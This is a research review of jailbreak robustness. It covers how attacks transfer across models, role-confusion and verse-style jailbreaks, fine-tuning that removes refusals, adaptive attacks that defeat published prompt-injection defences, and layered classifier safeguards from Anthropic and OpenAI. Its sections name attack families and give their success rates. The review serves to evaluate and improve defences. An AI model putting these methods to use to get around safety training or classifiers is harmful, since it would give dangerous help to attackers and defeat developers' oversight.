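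Ye and colleagues also tested an attack based on this confusion on six OpenAI models from 2025, including three versions of GPT-5. Without the attack, the models gave harmful answers to at most 4% of 313 requests. With it, the success rate ranged from 17% to 52% on the GPT-5 versions and exceeded 80% on the other three models. Rewriting the attack text in a different style while keeping its argument reduced the average success rate from 61% to 10%. Plausible arguments succeeded 63% of the time and absurd ones 60%, so the quality of the argument mattered much less than the style.

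The detector's scores also predicted success. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 attempts by how strongly the attack text registered as the model's own reasoning, and success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. But the attempts included both the original and rewritten texts, so much of this rise may reflect the difference between the two styles. A separate experiment avoided this problem by varying only the text around a fixed malicious command. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak a file, success rose from 2% to 70% as the command registered more strongly as coming from the user.

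The attack used a different text for each request, so it isn't universal in the sense of one fixed input. The idea carried over across requests and models, much as human players could use the ring strategy against several Go programs.

### Testing the explanations against each other

Similarity between models can't fully explain transfer, because it is the same in both directions. Between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, strings transferred much better one way than the other. Angell and colleagues averaged transfer in the two directions for each pair, which hides any such difference. The refusal direction can explain the difference more easily, because the two models can have different thresholds for refusing and the same string can affect one more strongly than the other.

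Shared pretraining data can't be the whole explanation either. Qi and colleagues' retrained model had the same pretraining as the original, but attack strings worked on it much less often, so safety training must matter too. This result also counts against Angell and colleagues' claim that strengthening a model's internal safeguards can't fix its vulnerability to attacks found on an imitation of it. Their results show that similarity between models helps attacks transfer, but they didn't test whether strengthened refusal training reduces that transfer.

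Meade and colleagues' weak strings failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2, but this isn't strong evidence against similarity, because Angell and colleagues found that transfer also depends on an attack's strength.

Role confusion probably explains a different set of attacks from the nonsense strings. The strings don't sound much like a user or a model's reasoning, so it is hard to see why a model would confuse them with either. Attacks in ordinary language can exploit role confusion, and may still lower the same refusal score. Meaning mattered less than we might expect in both Ye and colleagues' rewriting experiment and the string experiments. Rewriting the attacks in a different style ruined most of them, even when the argument stayed the same, and similarity of meaning between requests did little to predict whether a string would transfer.

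The evidence therefore fits a combination of causes better than any single cause. Different requests trigger some of the same refusal mechanisms, which helps one input work on many requests. Similar activations and refusal behavior across models can help that input work on another model, if its effect there is strong enough. Developers can change some of these causes through training, so future models won't necessarily have them.

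### What small open models can show about frontier systems

The models in Ball and colleagues' study have 1 billion to 13 billion weights, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for larger or proprietary models. The small models are still useful because researchers can intervene on them. If erasing a direction removes refusal from 13 models, it is reasonable to look for a similar direction in a larger one. But we can't apply a success rate or a regression coefficient from a small model to a frontier system.

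Some differences could make frontier systems harder to attack. Larger models may use more refusal directions, and a string that suppresses one may affect the others less. Reasoning before answering can help, but it also gives an attacker something to imitate, as Ye and colleagues' results on GPT-5 show. Models that resisted older attacks almost completely were vulnerable to one that exploited a newer part of their design.

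An outside attacker targeting a commercial product can't measure how much a string lowers the closed model's refusal score, so they have to find a string on a substitute model and hope it lowers the target's score enough. Even if it does, that may not help the string get past the product's classifiers, which are separate from the main model.

Developers of closed models have the weights, so they can measure how far a known attack lowers the refusal score after each round of training, even if the model still refuses. In the invented example, the attack lowered one request's score from 9 to 6 on model A and another's from 7 to 4.6 on model B, and both models still refused. These results would look equally safe in a test that recorded only refusals, although a slightly stronger string would make model B comply with its request but not model A.

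## Whether attacks keep working on later models and fine-tuned copies

A jailbreak that worked on an old model may stop working on a new one. Researchers can test the new model with the exact inputs that broke the old one, or they can use the same method to generate new inputs and see whether that type of attack still works. The results can differ a lot. The version of the Go program KataGo trained on ring positions never lost to the original adversary, but it lost most of its games to a new variant of the ring strategy.

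### Replaying known jailbreaks

0DIN runs a bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for jailbreaks and other weaknesses in AI systems. It also markets a scanner that companies can use to test their own systems. When a new model comes out, 0DIN tries its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on it. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports results for three successive Anthropic models, with 130 jailbreaks working on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5.

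These are falls of 30% and then 88%. We can't calculate success rates because Hall doesn't say how many jailbreaks the catalogue contains. He also doesn't say how many harmful requests a jailbreak had to unlock to count as working, so we can't tell whether any of the 11 were universal.

The count for Fable 5 is also provisional, because Anthropic suspended access to the model on 12 June 2026, which cut the testing short. Hall calls 11 a minimum and expects it to rise once 0DIN's community of researchers can try their own techniques on the model. But success with new techniques wouldn't mean that more of the old jailbreaks still work.

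A catalogue like this also makes older models look worse than they are, because people kept the attacks that worked on those models. Suppose researchers try 1,000 attacks on an old model, each with a 10% chance of working, and keep the 100 or so that work. Suppose also that the next model is just as easy to break but has unrelated weaknesses. Only about ten of the 100 attacks will work on it, a fall of 90%, although 1,000 new attacks would again produce about 100 successes.

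Real models share many weaknesses, so selection alone would normally cause a smaller fall. 0DIN asks its researchers to responsibly disclose the jailbreaks they find, which gives developers a chance to train against them. The fall from 91 to 11 is good evidence that copying an old jailbreak had become much less likely to work. 0DIN's business depends on models remaining breakable, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the improvement. But the counts are weak evidence of how hard it would be to find a new jailbreak for Fable 5.

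### Searching again on each model

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated known methods of attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from privacy to cybersecurity, and four families of attack. In three of them, another language model wrote a new prompt for each request:

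- Tree search develops several versions of a prompt at once and uses the target's replies to decide which to pursue.
- Iterative refinement rewrites a prompt after each refusal.
- Persuasion reframes the request once, without any feedback from the target.
- Fixed obfuscation applies ready-made disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, to every request.

The table shows the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

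| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fixed obfuscation almost never worked. It succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, out of nearly 47,000 attempts on each. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that one kind of encoded request worked far more often on GPT-4. The two studies used different models and standards of success, but developers seem to have largely succeeded in training models to refuse harmful requests in the disguised forms they can read.

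The other families come from papers published in 2024 and 2025, and they still worked on some requests. About half of the successes from tree search on the two Fable models came at the first step, before the attacker could learn much from the target's replies. So writing a new framing for each request probably mattered more than refining it repeatedly. These results are evidence that types of attack keep working on later models, but they don't show that any single prompt does. They also don't show that any attack was universal, because a prompt written for one request may fail on all the others.

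Robustness also didn't improve steadily from one model to the next. Fable 5 resisted tree search and persuasion attacks better than Opus 4.8, but the newer Fable 5.1 did worse than both. Most of the increase in attack success from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from persuasion, which had almost stopped working on Fable 5.

The increase is hard to interpret because Franco used a newer attacker model on Fable 5.1. A better attacker could raise the success rate even if the target were equally robust. Franco points out that tree search on child-safety requests became less successful, falling from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, which a better attacker wouldn't explain. Another of Franco's arguments relies on the two models performing the same under tree search, excluding attempts that got no reply, but the study's own results are 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. Franco considers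 the direction of the change defensible but its exact size uncertain. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would show whether the attacker explains the increase, but nobody had done so when the study came out.

The weakest topics also differed between models. On exploit development, attacks combining tree search and persuasion succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. Fable 5 had the highest rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%, despite having the lowest overall rate. An old result for one topic is therefore a poor guide to how a new model will handle another topic.

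### Answers, refusals and judges

Franco argues that much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from how often it gave no reply. Across both attacks, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. Counting only attempts that got a reply gives these success rates:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
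| Persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

On this measure, the models are similar under tree search but still very different under persuasion. But an attacker who gets no reply has failed, so the first table is a better measure of how well the models resisted. The adjusted rates are more useful as a warning about later versions, because some of a model's apparent robustness may disappear if its developer makes it reply more often to reduce over-refusal. Empty replies could also come from a filter around the model, in which case they wouldn't be evidence about refusal training.

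Franco counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judge models labeled it harmful. An earlier version of the study used three judges, one of which approved 99% to 100% of the answers it was given. The five newer judges still differ widely. Across all three targets, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20.0% of the answers harmful, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5%.

Attacks succeeded least often on Fable 5, however many judges had to agree. Fable 5.1 was less robust than Opus 4.8 only under a strict definition of harm. When one judge was enough, attacks succeeded 10.39% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.91% on Fable 5.1. When all five had to agree, the rates were 1.37% and 4.11%.

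All these rates may be too low, because the judges saw only answers that a preliminary scorer had flagged. For tree search on Fable 5.1, Franco used a different scorer, and the judges confirmed 93.8% of the answers it flagged, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5. The new scorer may have been stricter and missed more borderline successes. If so, the table understates the gap between the two models, which would counteract any advantage from the better attacker.

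### OpenAI's tests without the outer safeguards

A developer can switch off the classifiers and monitoring around its own model to measure refusal training more directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, in which attackers could adjust their approach over several turns of conversation. Sol did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI described the results as "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test.

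OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results for other topics and for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that each model resisted.

| Topic | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
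|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cyber | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

The test used a fixed set of prompts, which attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 5.8% mostly shows that those attackers succeeded, not that the model complied with 94% of harmful requests in ordinary use. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* makes this point, noting that Astra gets to "move last". The fixed prompts create the same problem as 0DIN's catalogue, so we can't read the difference between 59% and 91.5% as the improvement against new attacks.

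To guard against Astra having simply learned the test, OpenAI took half the prompts on each topic from an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data. It published only the combined scores, but Astra's 91.5% on cyber prompts means it resisted at least 83% of those from the unfamiliar attacker, even if it resisted every prompt from the familiar one. So Astra's robustness extends beyond the attackers it trained against. But the unfamiliar attacker's prompts were written to break older models, so they don't show what an attacker could do by studying Astra.

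The test with adaptive attackers comes closer to showing that. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt within the attacker's budget. If it withstands each attempt with probability q, and the attempts are independent, its chance of withstanding n attempts is:

qⁿ

If attempts were independent, a model that withstands 99% of single attempts would withstand ten in a row about 90% of the time, but 100 in a row only about 37% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but a model that scores high on single prompts can still have a serious weakness to persistent attackers.

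Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers that OpenAI describes as "quite different" from the ones it used in training. This is stronger evidence of better refusal training than the results on fixed prompts, since the attackers could respond to Astra's answers. The commentary notes that Astra's results were still far from 100% and concludes that someone determined to jailbreak it will succeed. That conclusion is about the model alone, and the monitoring around it might still stop such a person.

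GPT-6 Sol and Luna had the same types of data and training as Astra, and they also resisted far more jailbreaks than the previous generation. This suggests that the same training recipe can make more than one model robust. OpenAI cautions that Luna's higher scores may partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests. Astra seems to have mostly avoided this problem in biology. It scored 0.998 for safe answers to severe requests, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.978 for not refusing harmless requests, only slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.989.

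OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the improvement to new training techniques but doesn't describe them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether another developer could get the same results or which part of the training made the difference.

### Regression testing

AI developers can keep every jailbreak that has worked and try them all on each new version, just as software developers use regression testing to check that a change hasn't brought back an old bug. This is worth doing because even an update to an existing model can weaken refusal as a side effect of training for something else.

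OpenAI tested Astra in this way with its other safeguards switched on. The cyber jailbreaks already reported to OpenAI no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into attacks. Systematic variations on established attacks didn't either. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. It then added defences against those and continued testing.

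These results show that a perfect score on old attacks would be misleading. Judged on the old jailbreaks alone, Astra's cyber safeguards seemed to have no remaining weakness. The developer has already had a chance to fix every weakness that the old jailbreaks exploit, but a new attacker can look for undiscovered ones. Unlike a stored prompt, an attacker can also adapt to a new defence.

OpenAI used an automated search to find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards blocking harmful exchanges, the attacker completed 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI added defences, the attacker completed none with the same jailbreak.

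Without any blocking, the attacker completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% that Sol completed without a jailbreak. So Sol's refusal training offered almost no protection against this attack, and the fall from 10% to zero came from changes to the system as a whole. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tested Sol's safeguards, thought that blocking one input had not stopped others of the same type, and it expected further testing to find jailbreaks similar to those it had already reported.

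Regression tests can also go out of date when a developer updates a model without renaming it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, whose scores on difficult conversations about violent wrongdoing rose from 0.913 initially to 0.959 in May and 0.967 in June. These were not jailbreak tests, but they show that a product can change noticeably under one name, so a claim that an attack works on GPT-5.5 Instant should include the test date.

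The scores also can't be used to rank models from different companies, because each developer chooses its own attacks. The commentary on Astra puts Fable 5.1 roughly an order of magnitude ahead of it at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. But this is little evidence about which model refuses better, because a model can be good at ignoring injected instructions and still comply with a harmful request from its own user.

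### One style of attack on many companies' models

The same attack can also work on models from several developers. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful requests written as verse on 25 proprietary and open-weight systems. The systems were much more likely to comply with verse than with the same requests in prose, although the effect varied widely between developers.

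The title calls the attack universal, but only the style carried over from one request to the next. Each request needed its own poem, so the study doesn't show that one fixed input works on most requests. The attack resembles Franco's persuasion attacks and the role-confusion attacks that Ye and colleagues studied in this respect. A developer can't stop such an attack by blocking particular prompts, because the next prompt will use different words.

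Smaller models often refused the poems more reliably than larger ones from the same developer, possibly because they were worse at understanding requests written in verse. If so, this is another case of mismatched generalisation, and some of the smaller models' resistance could disappear as their successors get better at this.

The study compares systems available at one time, so it can't show how long the weakness will last. Developers can add verse to their training data, as they apparently did with encodings. The harder test is whether the next model also refuses harmful requests written in a style missing from that data.

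### Fine-tuned copies

Companies often take a model and train it further on their own data, for example to answer customers' questions. Jailbreaks that work on the original may also work on the copy, as *One Leak Away* found with Llama 2. But further training can weaken refusal, so users may not need a jailbreak.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal behaviour by training it on only ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Training on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened refusal, though less. A company could therefore make a model less safe without meaning to, and a provider that checks customers' training data for harmful examples would not catch the problem.

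The usual method of fine-tuning helps explain why. It adjusts the weights to make the desired answers in the new data more likely, so if the data contains no harmful requests, nothing directly rewards the model for continuing to refuse them. It also usually lacks the InstructGPT formula's penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

Fine-tuning on some harmless examples weakens refusal more than fine-tuning on others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmless examples selected as likely to weaken refusal. The model then complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with fewer than 20% after training on examples chosen at random. The amount of training data therefore poorly predicts how much a model will still refuse.

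Shallow alignment may be part of the reason, because fine-tuning would then need to change only the first few words of an answer to undo a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this in 2024 by limiting how much fine-tuning could change the model's first few tokens, and refusal held up better. But the limit only helps if whoever trains the copy chooses to use it, and someone who wants to remove refusals from an open-weight model can leave it out. Microsoft researchers reported in February 2026 that very little further training was enough to remove refusals from a range of open-weight models.

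A commercial provider has more control, because it can keep its classifiers and monitoring around a customer's fine-tuned model. It can also test the model with plain harmful requests and old jailbreaks before and after fine-tuning. The plain requests are essential. Suppose the original model refuses every plain request but answers 40% of the same requests when a jailbreak is added, while the fine-tuned copy answers 50% without the jailbreak and 60% with it. The copy might have given most of its harmful answers without the jailbreak. Anyone who tested only the jailbreak would conclude that the attack had become stronger, when the copy had lost much of its refusal training.

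## Controlled tests of defences

Researchers often test their defences on known jailbreaks, which people made to beat older systems. A filter that rejects gibberish, for example, might stop most of the nonsense strings from 2023 but none of the attacks written in ordinary sentences.

According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, attacks held back from training show whether a defence generalises beyond its training examples, while adaptive attacks show whether it has removed weaknesses or only moved them.

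### Twelve published defences re-tested

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Only two of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks. One, called RPO, adds an automatically optimised safety instruction to the prompt, and the best attack on it succeeded 98% of the time. The other, circuit breakers, trains the model so that its internal representations of harmful content no longer lead to a harmful answer. Its appeal is that the model doesn't have to recognise the attack, and the answer should become incoherent even if the model starts to comply. But Nasr and colleagues got past it on 100% of the harmful requests they tried.

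The other ten defences target prompt injection. For seven of these, the team ran a fixed attack and an adaptive search on the same models. The table shows the success rates.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
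| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt to emphasise the user's real task. The next four defences are separate detectors, and MELON runs the model twice and compares the model's actions in the two runs.

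The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any of the defences helped. The adaptive search showed that some did. Spotlighting cut its success rate from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search to overcome this.

The remaining three defences did no better. Two of them, MetaSecAlign and StruQ, are training methods. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones, and StruQ failed in every case the team tested. Data Sentinel uses a hidden secret key to detect tampering, but attackers still redirected the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

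The defences also added few queries to a successful search. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard, the largest increase on that model. These medians exclude searches that failed within the 800-query limit, so they somewhat understate the increase.

In a contest with more than 500 participants, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search had attempted. The search succeeded in only 69% of them, so an automated adaptive test can still make a defence look stronger than it is.

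These results are strong evidence that the 12 defences don't stop a capable attacker. They are weaker evidence of how hard it is to break a commercial product, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample resources and nobody was watching for suspicious accounts. Ten of the 12 results concern hidden instructions rather than refusal.

### Adversarial training and reasoning about rules

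In adversarial training, developers add attacks, paired with the desired refusals, to a language model's training data. Nasr and colleagues argue that this fails, as it did for image classifiers, if the attacks come from a fixed collection. The Go program KataGo remained vulnerable to new adversaries even after repeated rounds of attack and training.

OpenAI's results with Astra are more encouraging, but they compare it only with the company's earlier models, some of which resisted very few jailbreaks.

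The benefit of training a model to reason about a policy before it answers is harder to measure. OpenAI credits this training with helping its GPT-5.6 models resist attempts to get around safety rules. To measure the gain properly, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with this reasoning and one without, and let attackers adapt to each. Reasoning isn't enough by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons before it answers, and one universal jailbreak still removed almost all the protection that its refusal training provided.

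### Detectors that read activations

Another approach adds a detector that reads the model's activations, without changing the model's behaviour. Attackers can adapt to these detectors too. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) achieved attack success rates of up to 53.4% against a detector whose designers had reported 0%. They achieved at most 7% against their own replacement detector.

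Two other recent papers report good results for defences under adaptive attack. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested an activation detector on Llama 2. At most 19% of attacks both obtained a harmful answer and escaped detection, compared with an average of 74% for earlier detectors. *SelfGrader* (2026), which uses a model's token scores to detect jailbreaks, reports stable performance on Llama 3 8B against several attackers that adjust to its feedback.

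*DoubtProbe* (2026) describes a defence that needs no access to the model's internals. Its designers tested it on Qwen2.5-72B against three adaptive attackers, using 100 harmful requests. The attackers' lowest success rate was 4%, and the designers concede that stronger searches can still find weaknesses.

The people who built each defence also chose the attacks used to test it. The same was true of JBShield, whose designers even tried an attack modified to target their detector. These newer defences may be better, but their results don't show that they would survive a re-test by outsiders. The models tested are also mostly small or old, so it would be premature to expect the same rates on a 2026 frontier system.

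### Constitutional Classifiers

The most thoroughly tested classifiers come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The constitution permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model with no refusal training writes example requests and answers in each category. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the result.

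One classifier checks the user's input. A second checks the answer while the main model is still writing it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as it appears.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and told them how the system worked. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an answer from an unprotected model.

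None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to match the unprotected model's level of detail, no report succeeded on more than five. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends partly on Anthropic's strict definition, since a 75% threshold would require only eight of the ten questions.

Some of the successful attacks were also less dangerous than they looked. Participants exploited weaknesses in the grading as much as in the defence, scoring well by making questions vaguer or getting very long answers. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than an unprotected model's.

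The prototype's biggest problem was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that refuses this often can withstand thousands of hours of attacks and still be impractical as a product.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to estimate how much each layer of defence contributed. The attack success rate was about 16% on a model without refusal training and 14% on one with it, so refusal training contributed very little against these prompts. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. But this test also used fixed attacks, and most of the prompts had presumably already failed against the prototype, so 0.5% isn't a good estimate of how often a new attacker would succeed.

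A later version of the classifiers was much more practical. It reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic then ran a public challenge in February 2025. Its web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the eight questions. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automated grader to check whether an answer was good enough, which someone trying to make a weapon wouldn't have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although it could have updated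 them in a real product.

### A cheaper system in two stages

Anthropic's further testing found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across a longer text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request. These disguises can also make the model less capable. One such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

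*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced two separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The exchange classifier was harder to bypass than the pair but needed 50% more compute.

They reduced the compute needed by checking every exchange with a lightweight detector and sending only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. The detector can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage doesn't block anything.

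In the final version, the cheap detector is a linear probe, which turns the main model's activations into a score at each token:

harm score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and w and b are numbers learned in training. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. On a model with 27 billion weights, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

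The labels used to train the probe apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. Treating every token equally in training would penalise the probe for correctly giving the harmless beginning a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. This weighting also heavily penalises confident false alarms in harmless conversations.

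If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the two detectors worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. An attacker has to find an attack that gets past both and still produces a useful answer.

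The table compares four versions. A high-risk break is an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
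| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. The only high-risk break took 30 hours to find, and no attack succeeded on all eight questions. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

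The savings in compute are large and convincing. The evidence of greater robustness is weaker because it rests on very few breaks. If the final system were as easy to break as the original pair of classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The difference between the final system and the earlier two-stage version could easily be due to chance.

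The comparison of refusal rates also needs care. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two versions before it.

A bounty programme may also miss attacks that more skilled people can find. In the bounty programme for the earlier two-stage system, no reported attack produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on every question. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

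### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI also combines several layers of defence. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, classifiers monitor the model's activations on sensitive topics and can interrupt an answer. Other systems scan certain conversations and block unsafe output in real time, and others check for suspicious patterns across conversations. OpenAI limits the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities to approved users.

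OpenAI designed these layers on the assumption that severe harm usually takes many successful steps. In its biological threat model, an attacker would need repeated help with problems specific to their own work, so frequent refusals or account bans could stop them even if they got one harmful answer. This is a reasonable argument for layers, but it is weaker when a single answer, such as a working exploit, enables most of the harm.

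OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. This activity can include legitimate security work, so the figure doesn't mean the safeguards stop ten times as much harm. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards cause friction and lets users retry blocked prompts on a less capable model.

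For Astra, OpenAI focused more on the model's own refusals. It also made the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and gave its monitoring systems more context about those users. OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Other monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop it if it seems to be doing something unauthorised, which matters even when the user means no harm.

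### The cost of caution

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly block harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10 million requests are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

harmful requests stopped = 0.99 × 100 = 99

harmless requests blocked = 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

About one in 102 blocked requests is harmful. Improving the detection rate to 99.9% would stop about one more harmful request. If the developer did this by lowering the threshold, and the false-alarm rate rose to 1%, the classifier would block another 90,000 harmless requests.

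Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much damage the extra request could do. It might be worthwhile if the request could help someone start an epidemic, but probably not if it would only produce an insulting poem. This is one reason to use strict classifiers only for a few very dangerous subjects.

On 10 million requests, the 2025 prototype of Anthropic's classifiers would refuse about 4.4 million. The later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which would add 38,000 refusals to those the model already made. The final two-stage system would refuse about 5,000.

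A low average rate of false alarms can also hide a high rate for some users. Suppose 1% of the 10 million requests are about chemistry, and half of the 10,000 false alarms occur on those requests. Then 5% of chemistry requests are wrongly blocked, although the overall rate is only 0.1%. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

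Some defences make a model less useful without reliably stopping attacks. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Protect AI and PIGuard each cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded most of the time.

### Patching after discovery

A developer can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to fix each weakness quickly. After a report, the developer reproduces the attack, generates variations on it, retrains a classifier to catch them, and checks that the new classifier doesn't block too many harmless requests. Retraining a classifier is usually much quicker than retraining the main model. With Anthropic's method, the developer can also add a category to the constitution and generate new training examples from it.

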